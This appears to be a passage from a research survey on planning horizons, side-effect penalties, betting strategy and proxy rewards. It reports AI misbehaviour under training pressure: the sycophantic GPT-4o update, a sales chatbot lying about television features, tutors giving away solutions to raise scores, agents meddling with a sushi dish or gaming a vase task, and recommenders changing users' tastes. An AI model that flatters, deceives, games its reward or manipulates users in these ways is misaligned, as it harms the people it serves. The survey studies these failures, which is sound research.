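*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) tested the idea behind AUP more directly, by scoring agents on goals they learned about only after they had been acting for a while. It used 1,000 random goals for each of two levels. In the crate level, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent on 780 of them. In the other level, where the ordinary agent bumps into a pedestrian, the AUP agent did better on 493, which is no better than chance.

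The paper doesn't explain the difference. Few random goals may depend on the pedestrian, though that wouldn't justify running him over. When the later goal was the one the designers intended, AUP had a very large advantage in both levels. Random goals were therefore good enough to change the agent's behaviour, but a poor measure of how much the change was worth to people.

Random goals over individual states also become impractical in bigger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife, a set of computer-generated levels in which an agent builds patterns and should leave existing ones alone. AUP could work there with just one random goal, defined over a compressed version of what the agent saw. On one task, AUP earned 11% more reward and caused 61% fewer side effects than the same learning algorithm without it.

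Alex Turner, who writes online as turntrout, expects more trouble with effects far from the agent, such as those on the other side of the world, because they may not change what the agent could do. Any such penalty has this weakness. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. A robot that locks someone else's bedroom door may lose none of its own options.

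### Rewards for possible future tasks

People mind a broken vase partly because they may want to put flowers in it tomorrow. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this into a reward. At each step, the agent imagines that its current task has ended and that it must start an unknown new one from where things now stand. The extra reward is

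r(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task is over and otherwise 1−γ, the chance that it ends at this step. β sets how much future tasks matter. Each possible final state counts as a task, and all tasks are equally likely.

The horizon determines how heavily this reward penalizes side effects that delay a task without preventing it. Suppose one side effect makes a five-step task take 20 steps and another makes it impossible. The first reduces the reward by 79% as much as the second at γ = 0.9, 14% as much at γ = 0.99 and 1.5% as much at γ = 0.999. A far-sighted agent concentrates on avoiding permanent damage, as with AUP, but will tolerate making someone's task take four times as long.

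An older remedy rewarded the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This works unless the task requires an irreversible action. If the agent can't reach its goal without permanently moving a box, it loses the whole reward wherever it pushes the box, so it has no incentive to avoid wedging it in a corner. The future-task agent pushes the box somewhere useful, since some future tasks involve moving it.

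#### Taking the sushi away

The same reward can make an agent meddle. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish would make any future task that involves it impossible, so the agent takes it off the belt.

Suppose an agent can either take a customer's dish or let the customer eat it, and there are only two possible future tasks, one that needs the dish uneaten and one that needs it eaten. By the formula that Krakovna and colleagues derive, an agent with no other reward takes the dish when F(uneaten) is greater than (1−γ) × F(eaten), where F is the probability of each task. If the tasks are equally likely, this holds at every γ above 0. If the "eaten" task is nine times as likely, it holds only when γ is above 0.89, so an agent that looks far enough ahead takes the customer's dinner for the sake of an unlikely task.

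Their solution is a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible under the baseline. Since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, saving it earns no credit. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the results of actions are certain.

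In their experiments, the agent without a baseline interfered with the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both avoided side effects in the other levels where the researchers could compute the reward exactly. An agent that used a neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the hardest level, which had three boxes, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent. The agents with exactly computed rewards used γ = 0.99 and the neural-network agents used 0.95, but the method of computing the reward also changed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

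#### Which default to compare with

AUP compares each action with doing nothing from now on, while the future-task reward compares it with having done nothing since the start. Each comparison fails in a case that the other handles.

Suppose an agent has to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. AUP penalises the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so AUP treats the broken vase as the default and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A penalty that compared outcomes with the start, when the door was shut, would still give the agent a reason to close it.

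Now suppose the task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, where it will break if the agent does nothing. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, agents that compared the outcome with what would have happened if they had never acted rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Agents avoid this if they instead compare acting with doing nothing from that point on. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach, was used by one of the agents that failed. That agent failed at γ = 0.996 but reportedly passes when it ignores how long the states take to reach.

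#### Work since 2025

Recent proposals have mostly changed what the penalty measures and how much weight it gets, rather than its time horizon. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses AUP's baseline of doing nothing from now on, but the agent imagines how its actions would affect the value of the situation and is penalised only for harmful effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action, and sums the discounted result over time.

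*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with any score the designer chooses and adjusts λ during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* first rules out actions that are unacceptable for the person affected, then lets the agent pursue its own objective among the remaining actions, so the task is no longer traded off against a penalty.

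*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating agents built on language models, not when training them.

### Wealth as a stand-in for many goals

Wealth helps with many goals, but "maximise her wealth" is ambiguous when the outcome is uncertain, and the horizon makes the ambiguity worse.

Suppose a helper manages a woman's savings and can repeatedly bet any share of them at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Each unit staked earns an average profit of 0.2, so staking everything every round maximizes expected wealth. The alternative below is to stake 20% every time.

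| Rounds | Stake everything: average wealth | Stake everything: chance of having any left | Stake 20%: average wealth | Stake 20%: median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.6% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 83 million | about 10⁻²² | 50.5 | 7.5 |

The average of 83 million comes entirely from a winning streak that will practically never happen. A helper that maximised expected wealth would almost certainly bankrupt her, and a longer horizon would make bankruptcy even more likely.

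Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked instead at the rate at which wealth grows in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f, wealth is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many rounds, about 60% are wins, so the logarithm of wealth grows per round by

G = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

G is highest at f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2% a round. G is negative at stakes above about 39%, so someone who always stakes 40% of their wealth loses nearly all of it in the long run, even though their average return is 8% a round.

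Kelly considered a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire, and showed that the best growth rate of the gambler's wealth equals the amount of information the wire carries. A tip that is wrong 40% of the time carries 0.029 bits, so at even odds her wealth can grow in the long run by a factor of at most 2^0.029, or about 1.02, per bet. Empowerment is similar because it measures choice in bits. If the number of things the gambler can afford is proportional to her wealth, a helper that maximises the average number of bits of choice she ends up with will stake 20% of her wealth on each bet, while one that maximises the average number of things she can afford will stake all of it.

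Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), proved that the growth strategy is best in two long-run senses. In the limit of large target fortunes, no other strategy reaches the target sooner on average. And if a gambler's strategy doesn't become close to the growth strategy, the ratio of the growth strategy's wealth to the gambler's grows without limit.

Both results hold only if winnings compound. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should maximise his expected winnings, however many weeks he plays.

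### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the growth strategy almost certainly wins in the long run, but denied that everyone with a long horizon should therefore use it. His counterexamples, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson 2011, reprinted from 1971), are people whose utility from final wealth w is w^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of w if η = 1. A higher η means more caution. At η = 0 every extra pound is worth the same, while at η = 2 an extra pound is worth a quarter as much once wealth has doubled.

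For the 60% bet, the best stake for each person can be calculated exactly:

| η | Best stake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 4% |

These stakes are the same for one round, ten rounds or a million. A longer horizon doesn't move anyone towards 20%.

The loss from using the wrong stake can be large. For the person with η = 2, staking 20% is exactly as good as not betting at all, at every horizon. The typical result after 100 rounds is 7.5 times her starting wealth, but she minds the rare bad runs enough to cancel out that gain. Staking 10% over the same 100 rounds is worth as much to her as multiplying her wealth by 2.8 for certain. A helper that staked 20% to maximise growth would almost always leave her richer, but no better off by her own standards than if she had not bet.

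Suppose a person needs to double her money in three rounds and has no use for anything less. Staking 20% a round can't get her there, since three wins would give her only 1.73 times what she started with. Her best plan is to stake half her money first. If she wins, she stakes a third of what she then has, and if she loses that second bet, she stakes everything on the third. If she loses the first bet, she stakes everything in both remaining rounds. This plan works 65% of the time. Samuelson noted that people with bounded utility often do best by taking more risk than the growth strategy when they are poor and less when they are rich.

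Kelly had conceded much of this, writing that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

#### Why rare runs matter over long horizons

With more rounds, the share of wins is more likely to be close to 60%, but other shares still matter. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025; Larry Samuelson, not Paul) explains why. An unusual share of wins becomes exponentially less likely as the horizon grows, but its effect on wealth, and therefore on utility, also grows exponentially. For almost every utility function of this kind, the second effect outweighs the first for some unusual share, and that share determines the best choice.

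Except at η = 1, each person in the table bets like a growth maximiser who has the odds wrong. The actual chance of winning is 60%, but at η = 2 she bets as if it were 55%, and at η = 0.5 as if it were 69%.

If the horizon is long enough, such an investor would therefore not give up any fixed fraction of her growth rate, however small, to learn in advance how often she will win. One kind of future already dominates her decision, and she has prepared for it. In the valley, by contrast, the gain from the survey kept growing with the horizon. The two cases differ partly because the owner gave up only one period's income, whereas the investor would pay in every period and the cost would compound.

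Real people may be closer to Kelly than Samuelson's examples suggest. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which participants chose roughly as if η were 1 when gambles multiplied their wealth and 0 when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. This fits Kelly's advice for both cases, including the dollar a week, but it describes the participants as a group, so a helper would still need to know about the person whose money it was managing.

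### When long-horizon investors do agree

The portfolio turnpike theorems show which people's choices do converge. According to *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011), the best portfolio for a very distant date approaches that of an investor with a constant η. The value of η depends on how the person values extra money when she is already very rich. Two people with quite different attitudes to risk at ordinary levels of wealth can therefore make nearly the same investments for a distant date, if they would be equally cautious when very rich.

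Suppose a woman has 100 and must have at least 50 at the end, and her utility is the logarithm of whatever she has above 50. If safe interest is 3% a year, she can set aside enough to grow to 50 and invest the rest exactly as someone with η = 1 would.

| Years | She must set aside | Share she invests like someone with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 37.2 | 63% |
| 30 | 20.6 | 79% |
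| 100 | 2.6 | 97% |

A long horizon makes her special need almost irrelevant, but only because her money grows in the meantime. If her money earned no interest, she would have to set aside 50 at any horizon, and her choices would never converge. This is why the theorems assume that longer horizons lead to higher payoffs.

Convergence can also be slow. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) finds that its speed depends on how fast the present price of a guaranteed future payment falls as the payment date gets later, and on how quickly the investor's utility settles into its constant-η form as wealth rises. In the example, the price falls at the 3% interest rate, and after 30 years she still sets aside a fifth of her money.

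So a helper could invest for a distant date without knowing what the person will buy, or even the minimum she needs. It would still have to know her η at high wealth, because the best investments for people with η = 1 and η = 2 differ no matter how distant the date is.

Most people also spend some of their savings before the final date. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) shows that the agreement can then fail. If a person is cautious enough about both her spending and her final wealth, the share she should invest continues to depend on how rich she is, however distant the final date. The level of caution required depends on interest rates, the market's reward for taking risk, and how impatient she is to spend.

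## Engagement and approval: errors at short and at long horizons

Wealth and open options are proxies for things a person may want later, whereas clicks and ratings record what she liked just now. People click within seconds and usually rate within minutes, often before anyone can tell whether the article was worth reading or the advice worth taking. A longer horizon corrects some of the resulting errors but can also give a system time to change what people like.

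### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

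OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release did not catch the problem. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on much the same early approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding problems that early approval misses.

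Several things changed at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that early ratings can fail to reveal a problem, but weaker evidence that those ratings caused this one.

### Ratings collected in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, varied the timing of the rating and kept the task the same. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of three products with their prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. She then buys one or leaves. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature. If the product has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she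 paid.

One version of the chatbot trained on ratings that customers gave immediately after deciding. For the other version, a language model first simulated what happened next, and the customer rated the chatbot after learning the outcome. For instance, the customer might learn that the new television did not have 8K. Language models also played the customers during training.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

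Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, half with each:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received about the same immediate ratings. But the averages and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues report imply that about half the people advised by the first chatbot bought something without the feature they needed, compared with at most about 15% for the second.

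An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by lying. The simulated outcome depends on what she buys, not on what the chatbot told her about it, so lying no longer improves the rating. This holds even if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as the chatbot's answers don't affect them.

Liang and colleagues lengthened the period that the proxy covers, but the chatbot still plans no further than one conversation. This is similar to the Dead End experiment, where a longer look-ahead stopped the helper from blocking the passage.

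Shopping is an easy case for this method because a missing feature becomes obvious soon after the purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a simulator may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages. Advice about changing careers would need a simulation of several years, including the later decisions the person might make.

### When short and long experiments disagree

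Online platforms can observe real consequences if they wait. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured what people learn from seeing more or fewer advertisements. The researchers gave two groups different treatments for months, then gave both groups the same one. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

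To follow the change as it happened, they also drew a fresh group of users every day, who saw the new treatment that day but had spent nearly all their time with the old one. Comparing these groups with long-term participants showed that users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

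A short test can give the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose showing 20% more ads raises revenue by 20% at first, but people gradually become 25% less likely to click on each ad, and 63% of that drop comes in the first two months. At the end of a two-week test, revenue would be up 14%. It would fall below its old level after about 2.2 months and settle 10% lower. Total revenue since the change would stay above what the company would have earned without it for about 5.6 months, so a company that maximised revenue over one quarter would still choose more ads.

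However, such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that most of the 26 experts at a workshop did not see reversals between short-term and long-term effects as a common problem. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and removing the controls against clickbait and pages built to show ads had the largest effects. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

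The 95% figure is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but less so about a system that searches for whatever raises a short-term number most. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, so a team could send everyone a notification every seventh day. This might raise activity at 7 days without raising it at 60.

*Ranking by engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes a similar pattern in feeds. People stay longer with feeds ranked by engagement than with chronological ones, but the items with the highest predicted engagement are often clickbait, spam or misleading content.

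Better early signals may help. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in use among people who had rarely visited. Once the analysis accounted for how much content people had seen, the association with increased use reversed for several shallow signals but stayed positive for saving items.

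Even the long-term results mostly measure whether people keep using the product. Someone who returns every day for two years may find it valuable or be unable to stop, and counting visits won't show which, however long the experiment runs. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms continuously run experiments of at least 12 months and offer a feed that supports "long-term value to users", a broader aim than retention.

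### Training on late outcomes

If early signals are misleading, designers could train on late ones. The obstacle, according to *Position*, is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions produced a result. This gets harder as the horizon grows.

Suppose a person has 100 conversations with an assistant before she answers a survey about how her life is going. Even if nothing else affected her answer and every conversation mattered equally and independently, each would explain only 1% of the variation between people's answers. A researcher would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one conversation. Because jobs, illnesses and friendships also affect people's answers, the number needed would be considerably higher.

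*Position* adds that tests of single sessions miss harms that build up slowly, such as growing reliance on the assistant. It proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. The user would be free to overrule the assistant's advice.

#### A tutor rewarded for a later test

An intermediate option is to reward a whole conversation based on a result measured at its end. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) did this with mathematics tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The student was another language model, and a dialogue could last up to 22 turns.

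An earlier method tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so the easiest way to raise the score was to give the student the answer. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written, so only the student's own notes were available.

This removed the benefit of giving away the answer but did not penalize it. Without a penalty, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, with the same gain in the student's score. Macina and colleagues therefore applied a fixed penalty to any dialogue in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. Tutors trained this way more than doubled how often they asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward included no term for it.

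Training also made the tutors stop gradually withdrawing their support. Human teachers do this, for example by setting independent work, which helps students with later problems. Each training dialogue covered only one problem, so the tutors got no reward for it. Moving the reward to the end of a conversation corrected an error within the conversation, but the reward still ignored effects on later problems. The students were simulated, so the scores also don't measure how much a child would learn.

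#### Immediate and delayed credit together

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment in emotional support conversations. After each turn, the method estimates how far the user is from a target state. A reply earns immediate credit for reducing that distance and delayed credit for later reductions.

Suppose the distance is 10. The assistant asks a painful question, which raises it to 12, and the conversation that follows brings it down to 5. The question earns −2 in immediate credit, but the total credit from that turn on is +5. Delayed credit therefore gives the assistant a reason to ask a question that immediate credit alone would discourage. The designer still has to choose the target state, and a target of "feels reassured" could bring the flattery back.

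### Clickbait and a slightly longer horizon

In the cases so far, the signal came too early or too late, but the person's tastes stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study systems that can change those tastes. To the usual Markov decision process they add a variable θ, which stands for whatever in a person's state of mind affects how she evaluates things. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

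Recommenders usually collect clicks from the person as she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained to maximise total clicks therefore comes close to maximising

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

where θₜ is her state of mind at step t, s is the situation and a is what the system shows her. Nothing in this sum favours the tastes she started with.

In their clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more reward now but disillusions the user, which lowers later rewards. In a version with invented numbers, a user who trusts the feed gives 4 points for a good article and 6 for clickbait. Once clickbait has disillusioned her, she gives 1 point for a good article, which restores her trust, or 0 for more clickbait.

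A one-step optimiser shows her clickbait whenever she trusts it. Its score then alternates between 6 points and 1, averaging 3.5, while good articles would earn 4 every time. An optimiser that plans two steps ahead and replans after each step calculates that an article followed by clickbait would earn 10 points in total, while clickbait followed by an article would earn 7. It shows the article, then makes the same comparison at each later step, so it never shows clickbait.

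Replanning affects what the optimiser shows. If it instead plans once for a run of exactly ten steps, it shows nine articles and then clickbait, much like the simulated robot that threw itself forward at its time limit.

### The influence theorem

One might conclude that the horizon should be as long as possible. Carroll and colleagues prove that this creates a different problem, under the following conditions:

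- The world has finitely many states, and every action has a certain result.
- The person has two possible sets of tastes, the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁.
- Only a particular action in a state the system can reach changes her tastes, and she never changes back.

Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless future, judged at each step by the tastes she has then. Their Theorem 1 applies if, for some policy π and some ε above 0,

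r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

The first term is the average the system can earn after changing her tastes, starting from the state s′ that follows the change. The second is the highest average among all policies π₀ that start from s₀ and do not change her tastes. If the first term is larger, then for every sufficiently long horizon H, all optimal policies change her tastes.

In the proof, the system needs a fixed number of steps to reach the state where the change is possible, so it loses a limited amount of reward on the way. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, which outweighs this loss over enough steps.

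#### A small case

Suppose the same feed can also turn the user into someone who enjoys outrage. This takes ten steps, during which she gives no points, and from then on she gives 5 points for every outrageous post. Over H steps, the feed can earn at most 4H + 2 points if it leaves her tastes alone, by showing articles and then clickbait at the very end. Changing her tastes earns 5(H − 10), which is more when H is above 52. If she gave only 4.1 points for each outrageous post, changing her tastes would earn more only when H is above 430.

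With an endless future and a discount factor γ, the feed behaves in three ways:

| γ | What earns the most | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Clickbait whenever she trusts the feed | Under 3 steps |
| 0.67 to 0.978 | Good articles | 3 to 45 steps |
| Above 0.978 | Changing her tastes | Over 45 steps |

A designer who knew these numbers could get good articles by choosing a γ of 0.9, but there need not be any γ that favors good articles. If the feed could change the reader's tastes in one step and she then gave 7 points for outrage, clickbait would earn the most below a γ of about 0.59 and changing her tastes would earn the most above it, so good articles would not be the best choice at any horizon.

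#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the behavior that earns the most reward, which a real system might never discover. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unclear whether today's recommenders find harmful strategies that take a long time to work. The proof also doesn't cover cases where people's tastes change back, as real tastes can.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the change is bad. In one example, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 in total and leaving him alone earns 0. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman who doesn't want nudging but is glad of it once she has more energy. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet many people would object to the first and welcome the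 second.

Someone might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist would spoil the rest of Bob's life, his first rating of that step should be far below −100, and lower still for a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could go on answering each other without end. Adding up the two sets of ratings assumes that they share a scale, which the ratings alone can't establish.

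### Why no horizon removes every incentive

The clickbait incentive disappears as the horizon grows, and the incentive to convert Bob appears. Other patterns are possible too. In one case that Carroll and colleagues work through, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence earns more only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps:

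| Horizon | Leave her alone | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

They also construct an artificial example in which influence is best at every odd horizon and never at an even one.

A real system can influence people in many ways at once, and each can depend differently on the planning horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon to reduce clickbait. They point out that a longer horizon could, in principle, also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, which takes longer than getting them to click. Shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait. They conclude that changing the horizon alone is not guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

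Using either a person's initial tastes or his final ones to define reward can also cause problems. A therapy chatbot that maximises reward according to his initial tastes may go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. If it uses his final tastes, manipulating him can increase its reward even with a horizon of one step, because only the changed person's opinion counts. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness when advice changes what people value. The shopping experiment avoided this problem because customers needed the same feature before and after the purchase.

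Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which allows a policy only if the person would prefer it to inaction under any tastes she could come to have. This protects her whichever tastes she develops, but it can rule out every action. For Bob, the only policy the rule allows is never to show him conspiracy theories, even after he has come to want them.

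## Why training uses short horizons and what that does to proxies

In the examples so far, the designer could pick any γ. In practice, designers often use a shorter horizon than they would like because training gets harder as the horizon grows. Some also choose short horizons for safety. With a longer horizon, success becomes rare, distant rewards are noisy, errors in the agent's model of the world build up, and training episodes stop before the consequences arrive. Each of these problems also affects which proxies a designer can use.

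### Success becomes rare

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a small language model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. They chained school maths problems together, with each answer supplying a number for the next problem, and trained the model by rewarding only correct final answers. Before this training, the model solved 83% of single problems, 35% of chains of two and 3.6% of chains of five. It would have solved 39% of the chains of five if its errors had been independent, so keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill from solving single problems.

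A failed attempt gets no reward, whether the model went wrong at the first problem or the last, so the model learns little from it. The untrained model would need about 120 attempts at single problems to collect 100 successes, and about 2,800 attempts at chains of five. Motwani and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. Since the success rate falls exponentially with chain length, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially.

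Their remedy is a curriculum. The model trains on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on, which keeps the success rate high enough to learn from. In the simplified model, the number of attempts per update then grows only in proportion to the length. (The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget the shorter chains.) These are the percentages of chains solved after different kinds of training with equal computing power:

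| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Only chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths, mixed at random | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lengths one to five, in order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The model did worse on the longest chains after training directly on them than it did with no training. Training with the curriculum nearly tripled its success rate on those chains, though the model still failed nine times out of ten.

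According to the same analysis, a reward at every step works about as well as a curriculum, which helps explain why designers like proxies that give frequent rewards. But the step reward in the proof is unusually closely linked to the final outcome, because the agent receives it only while every answer so far is correct. Approval after each reply is just as frequent but lacks that link, and a reward for an intermediate step can lead an agent to stay at that step.

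*ATTNSR* (2026) tries to derive frequent rewards from the final result. When a language-model agent finishes a task, the method gives extra credit or blame to the earlier steps that the model later drew on most heavily. On simulated household tasks, this raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, while a version that allocated the extra reward by position alone reached 92.3%. On a web-shopping task, success rose by less than a point and the official score fell by one. The extra rewards don't cancel out over an episode, so they could in principle change which policy is best, but they never total more than a quarter of the largest possible final reward.

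### Distant rewards are noisy

Even when reward is plentiful, a learner has to work out which action produced it. Suppose an action earns a person 1 point after 20 steps, while unrelated events randomly change her reward at every step, typically also by about 1 point. The learner compares discounted totals from runs with and without the action.

At γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks the gain to 0.12 points, which is hard to detect. At γ = 0.999, the gain keeps 98% of its size, but the total includes the noise from about a thousand steps. The learner needs 4.7 times as many runs at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.99, and 6.9 times as many at γ = 0.999. The best value for this delay is about 0.976, a horizon of roughly 40 steps, and extending the horizon further makes the effect harder to detect.

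Most learning algorithms reduce this noise by using a learned estimate of each state's value, but small errors in the estimate can also matter more at long horizons. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay put for a tiny reward at every step or walk a long way to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If the tiny reward is 0.01 and the walk takes 100 steps, walking is better when γ is above about 0.955.

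At γ = 0.99, delaying the walk by one step lowers the value of the agent's position by only about 1%, and at γ = 0.999 by 0.1%. An error of that size in the agent's estimates could make it stay, and since it faces the same choice at the next step, it could stay forever. Denis shows that the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one can be arbitrarily small, so an almost perfect value estimate can still produce a policy with a much lower average reward.

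Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, note that deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable at long horizons. Researchers therefore adjust γ until training works, although this also changes the problem the agent is solving.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

A planning agent needs a model of what its actions will do, and usually has to estimate it from limited data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) shows that such an agent can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge its performance.

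They explain this as overfitting, which means fitting a theory to accidents in the data. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. If the rewards are known and γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so only one policy can come out best (barring ties). With γ near 1, at least 256 policies could come out best, depending on what the model predicts. The planner then has many more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of an error in the model.

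Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has seen n results of every action in every state. Write γₑ for the discount factor used to judge the result and γ for the one used to plan. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The left-hand term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The right-hand term is the loss from relying on the model, and it grows with γ but shrinks as the agent gets more data.

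The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. At γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the left-hand term alone is 98, and no policy can lose more than 100. Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 random problems, with γₑ fixed at 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best planning γ was between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data.

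They found the same pattern when the agent had a perfect simulator but too little time to use it fully. In a game about collecting rocks, the agent simulated possible futures before each move. It always earned the most with an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

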